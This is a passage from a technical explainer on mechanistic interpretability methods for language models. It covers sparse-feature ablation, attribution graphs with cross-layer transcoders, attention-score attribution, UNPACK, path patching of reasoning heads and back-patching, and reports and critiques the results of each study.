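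This classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers inspected them, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated, raised accuracy to 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect.

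The task was easier than it looked. A later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that ablating only the 10 features right after the embedding layer, which mostly stand for particular words, already gives 85.6%. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies, without an SAE, gave 93.7% for a classifier trained on layer 1. The post criticises the Bias in Bios dataset and leaves open whether the SHIFT editing method would help on harder problems. The SHIFT experiment also doesn't test the causal graph's edges, because the researchers chose what to ablate by inspecting nodes.

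### What pooling positions loses

Marks and colleagues gave each feature a separate node at each token for the agreement sentences, which follow templates. They could not do this for the biographies, because the same position has a different role in every text, so they summed each feature's effects over all tokens and then averaged over the texts. They did the same for thousands of behaviours found automatically by clustering contexts from a large text corpus.

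Pooling keeps the layer order but loses the token order, so it can create false chains, as merging the two roles of head 1.4 could. Suppose feature A is active only at token 9, feature B in a later layer is active at tokens 3 and 9, and feature C in a still later layer is active only at token 3. A influences B at token 9, and B influences C at token 3, so the pooled graph contains the chain A → B → C. But A cannot influence C, because C is active only at an earlier token. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when they are summed, as they do for attention heads.

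### Whether features have the effects their scores suggest

A feature's label describes when it is active, which may not match what it does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", they ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by how closely their activity tracked the answer across prompts. Ablating the top feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

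Guo and colleagues then tried to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. A gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. A prediction based on how the feature's activity correlates with the answer was right in only 17% to 35% of them. That is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong and partly because the correlation used only the last token, where many of the features are never active.

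This supports choosing nodes by gradient scores, as Marks and colleagues do, rather than by their labels. But the scores are only estimates, and when Guo and colleagues raised a feature to five times its highest observed activity, most estimates were off by more than half of the true effect.

Guo and colleagues measured effects on the output. Edges between features have an additional problem, because many SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2, and three features at the next layer have scores of 5, 3.1 and 3. Ablating an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.9. The third feature now outranks the second, so the second coefficient drops from 3.1 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 3. A graph based on slopes predicts a drop of 0.2 for the second feature and no change for the third.

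Such swaps are common. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of SAEs. The paper's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, and selects the top k again. This reduced the median error by 84% on a pair of SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Direct ablation, as in the GPT-2 small study, includes the swaps because it reruns the next layer's SAE.

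Averaging an edge or node score over many prompts can also hide large differences between prompts. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's logits. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to fixed information, such as a fact, had more consistent effects than features tied to operations that depend on the context.

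Two feature graphs of the same model can also have different edges because their builders used different SAEs. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, where the expected effect is clear. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each combination of model and SAE separately, ablating these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating comparable features did. Ablations in early layers mainly disrupted later layers, while those in late layers mainly changed the output. But when they matched features for the same 627 words in two families of SAEs, on the same Gemma models, the effects on later layers were significantly larger in one family than in the other.

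## Attribution graphs with attention patterns held fixed

A gradient only estimates an edge between sparse features, because much of the influence passes through MLPs, which are not linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the estimate by building a substitute model in which one feature's direct effect on another is linear. They draw the substitute's computation on one prompt as an attribution graph, then test parts of the graph on the original model.

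### A substitute for the MLPs

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features out of a large set, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

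ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual state at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are the CLT's learned encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and feature activity.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. The largest one for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with 88 active on average.

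To test the substitute alone, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the CLT and let attention run as usual. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they had kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors at one layer feed into the next, and a substitute that disagrees with the model on half the prompts is a poor basis for explaining it.

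The graphs therefore use a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction at every layer and token. It also fixes the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to the tokens it reads) and the normalisation scales at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original exactly, even if the CLT is bad, because a worse CLT only makes the corrections larger.

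*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already combined transcoders with fixed attention. Ameisen and colleagues added the cross-layer features and the correction terms.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- an active feature at one layer and token
- the embedding of an input token
- an error node for each layer and token, which holds the correction term
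- the logit of a possible next token

Error nodes have no incoming edges, since nothing in the substitute accounts for them. The weight of an edge from a feature s to a feature t is

weight(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is how active s is, and w(s → t) is how much each unit of s adds to t's input without passing through another feature. To find w, the researchers take the vectors that s writes, carry them through the residual stream and the attention heads, and match the result against t's encoder vector. With attention and normalisation fixed, each of these steps multiplies by a constant.

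Suppose, with invented numbers, that s has an activity of 4 at token 3, and that t reads a later layer at token 7. One head connects the two tokens, with an attention weight of 0.5. With an attention weight of 1, each unit of s would add 0.6 to t's input, so w is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the edge has a weight of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If t's other incoming edges are 0.9 and −0.4, its input is 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.7. This is above t's threshold, which we set at 1, so t is active at 1.7. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same exact sum when it applies the method to Google's Gemma 3 4B, with a separate transcoder for each layer.

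### Adding up influence along all paths

The edges follow the forward order, with each feature placed at the layer it reads, so the graph has no loops.

This makes it easy to add up indirect influence. Let the matrix A hold the weights of all direct edges. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and the matrix A² gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. In a graph with a loop, paths could go round forever. Here the layers limit their length, so the powers of A eventually become zero and the sum is exact:

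B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Take three nodes, with edges of 0.5 from a to b, 0.4 from b to c, and 0.1 from a to c:

| | a to b | b to c | a to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct edges) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A² (two-edge paths) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| A³ (three-edge paths) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (total) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Two thirds of a's influence on c passes through b.

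Before they sum the paths, Ameisen and colleagues replace every weight with its absolute value and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the example, the rest of the input to b and c would come from nodes outside the table. The resulting influence scores rank nodes by importance but don't show whether they help or hurt. If the direct edge from a to c were −0.1, the two routes would partly cancel, leaving 0.1, but the influence score would still be 0.3.

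### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. Among these nodes, they keep the strongest edges that together account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph has 27 nodes when the node threshold is 70%, 55 at 80% and 236 at 95%.

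Pruned graphs are still hard to read, so the researchers also group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node, so a higher score means less of the graph is unexplained error. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the average score by a further 0.04 by letting a CLT's layers share one budget of active features.

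CLTs also shorten the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length seven made of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merges them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other across layers in the per-layer graph. If the original model also uses this reinforcement, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism. A CLT feature's layer shows only where it reads from the residual stream, and the feature may replace computation that the original MLPs do in much later layers.

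### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote a group of features that the researchers label "say Austin". The word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The researchers conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

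They then tested the graph in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

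In another test, the researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The Sacramento result is stronger evidence than the changes in feature activity. In these experiments, the researchers fix the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the later layers recompute. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features match the graph by construction. The effects in later layers, and especially on the final answer, could have contradicted the graph. But suppressing features beyond zero is a strong intervention, and Ameisen and colleagues note that they often need it to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

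They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, ablating every feature in each graph. The graph's influence value for a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating one on the other. Agreement was worse over longer distances. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Long chains in a graph therefore need testing the most.

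The Dallas graph is also an example selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How this differs from patching

Path patching and ACDC measure each edge by intervening in the original model, and EAP estimates the result of doing so. An attribution graph's edges come from the substitute model. Researchers then intervene in the original model only to confirm selected parts of the graph, so most edges are never tested there.

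Attribution graphs also need no corrupted prompt, which makes them useful for exploring a behaviour without a hypothesis. But each graph contains only features that are active on its one prompt, so it omits any feature that matters because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

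A high replacement score doesn't guarantee a good substitute either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups this score with measures of how well a transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs, and argues that researchers should also check whether the whole substitute behaves like the original, including when they perturb it. In a joint report by five research groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their co-authors describe further training that brought a substitute for GPT-2 closer to the original's output, cutting the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also call attribution graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

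### What fixed attention hides

The method's largest gap comes from holding attention patterns fixed. In the invented example above, the attention weight of 0.5 entered the edge as a constant, so the graph shows what the head moved from token 3 to token 7 but not why the head attended to token 3.

An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns doesn't explain why heads attend where they do, which is sometimes the whole question. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which means roughly that the model wrote "Sally" because the word had appeared before. An induction head would find the first "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph leaves this step out. An attribution graph of an IOI sentence would have the same problem.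 It could show name movers copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads direct them to "Mary" by changing their queries.

Testing the graph by intervention doesn't reveal the gap, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed in those experiments as well.

The same limit applies to *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026), a study of why models give wrong answers when a search system has supplied them with documents. Guo, Lin and colleagues add up the influence between features to get graphs with one node per token and layer. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question-answering datasets. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more edges and more activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), and their influence was less concentrated in a single node.

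These differences can help to detect errors, which is how Guo, Lin and colleagues use them, but they are weaker as an explanation. Adding edges to a graph tends to lengthen its longest path, so the first two differences may be the same difference. And when a model has several documents to choose from, it is important to know why it attends to one passage over another, and graphs with fixed attention can't explain that.

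### Attribution through queries and keys

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a partial solution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They break down the query-key score, which determines how strongly a head attends to a token. The score is the product of the residual states at the query and key tokens, with a fixed matrix in between. If each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of query-token and key-token features, plus terms for the bias and the error.

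Suppose the query token has two features with activities 2 and 1, and the key token has two with activities 3 and 1. The head's matrix gives a weight of 0.5 to the pair of first features, −1 to the pair of second features, and 0 to the mixed pairs. The score is then 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 2. The first pair increases attention to the key token, and the second reduces it. With 100 active features at each token, there would be 10,000 such terms, so the researchers list the largest.

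Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carry each edge. Information can take a huge number of routes through different heads between features many layers apart, so they go back to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and they can calculate each head's share of it, which they call its head loading. But they lose the exact linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide.

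In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by moving information from "Aunt". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

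Two similar edges can also support opposite answers. The model outputs "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer get strong input from fairly similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

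The method explains attention scores, but the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A full explanation has to cover why the head did not attend to them instead, which researchers still have to investigate by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer to "correct answer" features at the option "1945", but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a simpler description by splitting the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, including ones for categories of meaning.

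### UNPACK

UNPACK, a method from May 2026, traces attention in the original model and needs no substitute. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, start from the fact that attention heads and MLPs have the same form:

output = φ(S) U

S holds selection scores, φ turns them into weights, and U holds the values to be added up. In an attention head, S contains the query-key scores and φ is the softmax. In an MLP, S contains the inputs to the neurons and φ is the activation function. UNPACK traces both the values and the selection backward from the answer's logit.

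Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit of "Mary", 2 of them by reading the token "Mary". UNPACK splits these 2 points equally among the head's query, key and value, giving each 2/3 of a point. If an earlier head supplied half of the query's contribution to the score, that earlier head gets 1/3 of a point. The procedure then repeats for that head. Each step goes to an earlier layer, so every path ends at an input token. UNPACK distinguishes query, key and value connections, as PEAP does, but needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. The equal split is a convention and doesn't measure whether the query, key or value mattered most.

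Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK recovers the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts. They started from each known head and ranked the earlier heads by their credit through the expected input. A connection counted as found if a head of the right type was among the top 100 upstream components:

| Connection | Input | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name movers | Query | 100% | 1 |
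| Duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition heads | Value | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads → S-inhibition heads | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token heads → induction heads | Key | 98% | 3 |

The top-100 criterion is lenient, so the median ranks are more convincing. UNPACK also gave "Mary" more credit than any other token on 97% of the prompts. A version that traced only the keys did so on 21%, so much of this behaviour depends on the other two inputs.

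Chen and colleagues also traced what favours the wrong answer, "John". The first "John" got 22.2% of the positive credit and the second got 7.3%. When no name repeated, a name in that second position got 23.9% of the credit for that name. This fits the circuit, in which the second "John" causes that name to be suppressed. The first "John" also got more credit than the second in all five Pythia models they tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

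These tests compare UNPACK with a circuit that researchers already knew, and the ranking in the table depends on knowing which input to look at. If researchers don't know that, MLPs and early heads can rank high just because many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues also ran knockout experiments on the Pythia models and report that UNPACK's connection scores predict the measured effects. But the paths show how the model produced its answer on one prompt. UNPACK never removes anything from the model, so it can't detect whether a backup head would take over if another head failed.

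## Graphs of attention heads during step-by-step reasoning

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token they write becomes input for the next. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) presents graphs of attention heads for this written reasoning in five open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4.

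Each problem gives facts, which are single letters, and rules such as "If I then A". The model has to work out whether another letter is true. In each step of the solution, it names one or two known letters as premises, names a rule, and writes the letter that follows. One step might use the premise I and Rule 4 to derive A.

Nguyen and colleagues first fed correct solutions to four of the models and recorded the probability of each token. Most tokens were easy to predict. The graphs cover the three decisions where most of the uncertain tokens occurred: which premise to select, whether to add a second premise, and which rule to apply.

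### Paired prompts

For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ only in something the decision depends on:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | One letter the solution uses becomes another | A different premise |
| The conditions of two rules | E follows from B alone, or only from B and R together | Stop after B, or add R |
| The content of two rules | "If L then N" is Rule 3, or Rule 2 | A different rule |
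| The premise already written | I, or V | Rule 4, or Rule 8 |
| The worked examples | They search breadth-first, or depth-first | A different premise |

Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so every position in one matches a position in the other. During these runs, the researchers supply the solution text up to the decision instead of having the model generate it (teacher forcing), then compare the logits of the two candidate tokens.

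A head's sufficiency score is the normalised patch effect from the IOI example, the share of the lost logit difference that restoring the head recovers. The necessity score measures how much of the clean behaviour remains after corrupting the head in the clean run, so a lower score means the head is more necessary. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the clean token is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and corrupting the head in the clean run lowers it to 3. The necessity score is then (3 − (−4))/8 = 0.875.

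### Reading heads and decision heads

The researchers patched each head at two places. Restoring a head's output at the changed tokens, such as the altered rule, tests whether what the head computes there matters. They call the heads that score highest on this test reading heads. Restoring a head's output at the token just before the decision identifies decision heads. A head can belong to both groups because the groups are defined by patch location.

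In all five models, reading heads are concentrated in earlier layers than decision heads. The forward order explains part of this. A head's output at a rule can reach the decision only if a head in a later layer moves it to a later token, so a head in the last layer cannot be a reading head.

On new prompts, restoring the top 30 heads for each decision recovered nearly all of the logit difference for premise selection and rule selection, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. Thirty heads are about 3% of the 1,024 in Llama. The best single head for rule selection in Llama recovered more than 30% on average.

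Restoring heads this close to the output is a fairly easy test, as it was for the circuits of models that grade text. But corrupting the same heads in the clean run largely removed the behaviour, so the models do depend on them. Restoring or corrupting most groups of reading heads had much weaker effects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that several heads read the same information, so backup heads can replace corrupted ones. The heads that respond to the search order in the worked examples also had weak effects, which varied more between models and prompt formats.

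### Total-effect path patching

To connect the selected heads, Nguyen and colleagues used a variant of path patching that measures a total effect. With head 10.2 in Llama as the sender and head 14.23 as the receiver, it works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of 10.2.
2. Run the clean prompt with this corrupted output in place of the usual one. Let everything after it recompute, and record the output of 14.23.
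3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing only the output of 14.23 with the recorded one. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

The edge's score is 1 minus the necessity score from the last run. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the logit difference falls to its corrupted level. The researchers test only pairs in which the receiver is in a later layer.

In the original path patching, Wang and colleagues froze all other heads while recording the receiver. Without freezing, an edge can include any route between the two heads. Suppose 10.2 affects 14.23 only by changing a head in layer 12. With the other heads frozen, the edge from 10.2 to 14.23 would score zero. In the total-effect version, the edge gets a positive score, and if the layer-12 head is not among the selected heads, the graph does not show that it was involved. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe their edges as causal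 dependencies between heads, not as evidence of direct communication.

The score also favours receivers with a strong effect on the output, because the last run can't change the output more than fully corrupting the receiver would. Suppose that fully corrupting one receiver lowers the logit difference by 0.30 and fully corrupting another lowers it by 0.05. A sender that moves the first receiver a quarter of the way to its corrupted output scores about 0.075, if the effect is proportional. A sender that completely controls the second receiver scores only 0.05. The graph would rank the first edge higher, although the second receiver depends far more on its sender.

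Nguyen and colleagues drew the strongest edges between the top five heads for each role. In Llama, the edges from 10.2 to 14.23 and from 12.3 to 13.4 carry information about the conditions of rules. Heads 10.1 and 10.2 read several kinds of information, and 17.24 helps to select both premises and rules. The researchers describe heads like 17.24 as hubs that combine information. But a head with a large effect on the output would have high-scoring edges whether or not it combined information, so its central place in the graph is weak evidence that it does.

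### Removing the heads

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the top heads, by setting their outputs to zero, while the models wrote their own solutions. They removed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads for each decision, or the top eight of each in phi-4. The table gives the percentage of correct reasoning steps after each removal. With no heads removed, Llama got about 50% of steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%.

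| Model | Rule-selection heads removed | Premise-selection heads removed | Stopping heads removed | All three removed | Solutions still in the right format, all three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| phi-4 | 8.4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the same number of random heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers. Without the selected heads, every model except Qwen3-4B still wrote solutions in the right format, but with the wrong content. In one case, phi-4 started from the fact that "Rex is a jompus", cited the rule "Each numpus is fruity", and wrongly concluded that Rex is a numpus. It then added "numpus" to its list of known facts, which was the correct step given that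 conclusion.

Removing all three groups of heads also lowered scores outside these puzzles, both on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by more on two established reasoning benchmarks. Some of the damage may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, since a head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use. The researchers removed whole heads, which are the graph's nodes, but no individual edges, so the evidence for the edges is still the path-patching scores.

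### Layer order and written order

The written solution gives the premise before the rule, but the layer order in Llama's graph suggests that the model selects the rule first. The main heads for matching rule conditions are in layers 13 and 14, those for selecting a rule in layers 17 and 28, and those for selecting a premise in layers 18 and 30. In all five models, matching conditions comes before selecting a rule. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the layer order reflects the models' internal structure and not the prompt format.

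It makes sense that matching comes early, because a premise is useful only if some rule applies to it. But layers give the order of computation only within one token, or within one forward pass over a fixed text, so the layer numbers don't show that the model selects the rule before the premise. The model makes these two decisions at different tokens, and it runs all its layers to write the premise before it starts on the rule, so layer 30 at the premise runs before layer 17 at the rule.

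### Influence through generated tokens

When a model generates text, a late layer can affect an early one, because the last layer determines which token the model writes and that token enters the first layer at the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) note in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that this is the only route from deep layers to shallow ones in a standard transformer, and that it carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual state consists of thousands of numbers.

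More edges are possible when the model generates tokens than when the text is fixed. In the earlier grid of three layers and three tokens, a fixed text lets 18 of the 36 pairs of states carry influence. If the model generates tokens 2 and 3, any state at token 1 can change what token 2 is, and so change the state at every layer there. The same holds from token 2 to token 3. All 36 pairs can then carry influence, including the one from layer 3 at token 1 to layer 1 at token 2.

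The graph still has no loops, because no influence goes back to an earlier token, but the nodes now need sorting by token first, then by layer. Sorting by layer first would reverse the arrow from layer 3 at token 1 to layer 1 at token 2.

Teacher forcing prevents a mistake in one step from reaching later steps through the text. If a patch makes the model favor the wrong premise, the supplied text still contains the right one, so the mistake can't affect the rule decision that way. The graphs of Nguyen and colleagues therefore explain one decision at a time and can't show one decision causing the next. The prompt pairs that change an already written premise partly make up for this, since they show which heads respond to that premise. In the removal experiments, mistakes can still pass through the text, so the measured damage includes the effect of early mistakes on later steps.

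*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's influence by having the model rewrite the reasoning that follows it, so the measurement includes effects that pass through later sentences. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sentences that make a plan or manage uncertainty had more influence than those that calculate or retrieve facts. A graph built from these measurements has sentences as its nodes, so it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

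Attention can read the states that the model stored while it processed the prompt, so these states can influence generated text without passing through the written tokens. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, skipped one layer during prompt processing and then let the model continue normally. The later computation still changed, and skipping a middle layer tended to change it most.

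Some researchers have added a wider route from deep layers to shallow ones. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Feedback Transformer, which lets the lowest layer at each token use the highest-level states of earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues instead pass on a shortened list of the model's next-token probabilities together with the chosen token. On a task that requires tracking 12 permutations in a row, their two-layer model was always right, while a transformer of nearly the same size performed at chance even with eight times as much training. A graph of either design would need edges that are impossible in a standard transformer.

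### Back-patching

Researchers can also add an artificial backward edge to an ordinary model. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hopping Too Late* to find out why models fail at two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify first the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The researchers chose questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own.

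They suspected that the model often identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse. To test this, they saved the residual state at one token in a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same token. The model could then use the layers in between to process the saved state.

This back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. At the last token, patching the state from an upper layer into a lower one worked best. The result supports the idea that these models often store the necessary knowledge but have too few suitable layers left to use it.

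The back-patching figures are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. They note that back-patching is not a practical way to get answers, since only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Back-patching preserves the forward order because the state it inserts was saved from a finished first run. It shows what a backward edge would do if the model had one, so a graph of the model's normal computation shouldn't include that edge.

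The explanation that the steps run too late is in dispute. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions with up to four steps by inserting residual states into another prompt and reading the model's output. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the question's subject, between layers 5 and 6. They found no such reversal for two-step questions.

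Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. On this account, back-patching helps because it lets the model try again to recall a fact. But a state can contain a readable answer that the model never uses, so an answer that appears early doesn't prove that the model has solved the question by then.

### The same facts under two instructions

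A graph of reasoning heads also depends on the question in the prompt. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (October 2026) told models whether a small graph had edges from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. Under one instruction, models had to say whether the path from A through B to C exists, and under the other, whether A connects directly to C. The researchers kept the facts the same and compared the two instructions on graphs where the right answers differ.

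In each of five models, the study used three heads, labeled H1 to H3 in layer order, and a residual state in a later layer. It shifted a head's output up and down at the last token and measured the response in any later heads and the residual state. All other components stayed active, so these are total effects. The table gives the effects of H1 in Falcon-H1-1.5B, with both the shift and the response in standard deviations of normal activity.

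| Receiver | Path question | Direct-edge question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual state | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The effect on H3 more than doubles, and the effect on H2 changes sign and shrinks to nearly zero. But all these effects are small. Shifting H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by only one or two hundredths of a standard deviation.

A second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, used prompts that asked whether a particular numbered fact was present. Mohapatra and Bassett left the question unchanged and added a vector to the residual states before layer 12. The vector was the average difference between the states for "Fact 2" and those for "Fact 1". Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. H2 and H3 then responded mostly to the other fact, and their influence on later components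 moved closer to the pattern for the other question.

The two heads account for very little of the switch in the answer. Restoring either one to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the logits. Most of the effect must pass through other paths, or other components must compensate when a head is restored.

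## Graphs inferred from patch effects, with the order imposed as a rule

Path patching needs separate runs for every pair of components, so Nguyen and colleagues drew edges between only a few selected heads. Patching one component at a time takes far fewer runs, and Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri build whole graphs from the results. They patch each component on many prompts, compute edge weights from statistics of the patch effects, and sort the components by layer and then by token to give every edge a direction. They also test whether a classifier can predict which kind of corrupted prompt a graph came from.

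### Three formulas for an edge

The nodes are residual states in GPT-2 small. The main experiments use 120 of them, one for each combination of 12 layers and 10 tokens. The task is a version of IOI, with prompts such as "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", which the model should continue with "Alice". For each type of corruption, the researchers made 100 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The patch effect of a state u, written E_u, is the change in the right name's logit when they restore u in the corrupted run. Each state then has a list of 100 patch effects, one per prompt. Three formulas turn these lists into edge weights:

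| Edge weight from u to v | How to compute it | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-influence | Correlation between the effects of u and v across prompts | None |
| Partial correlation | The correlation that remains after a linear adjustment for the effects of all other states | None |
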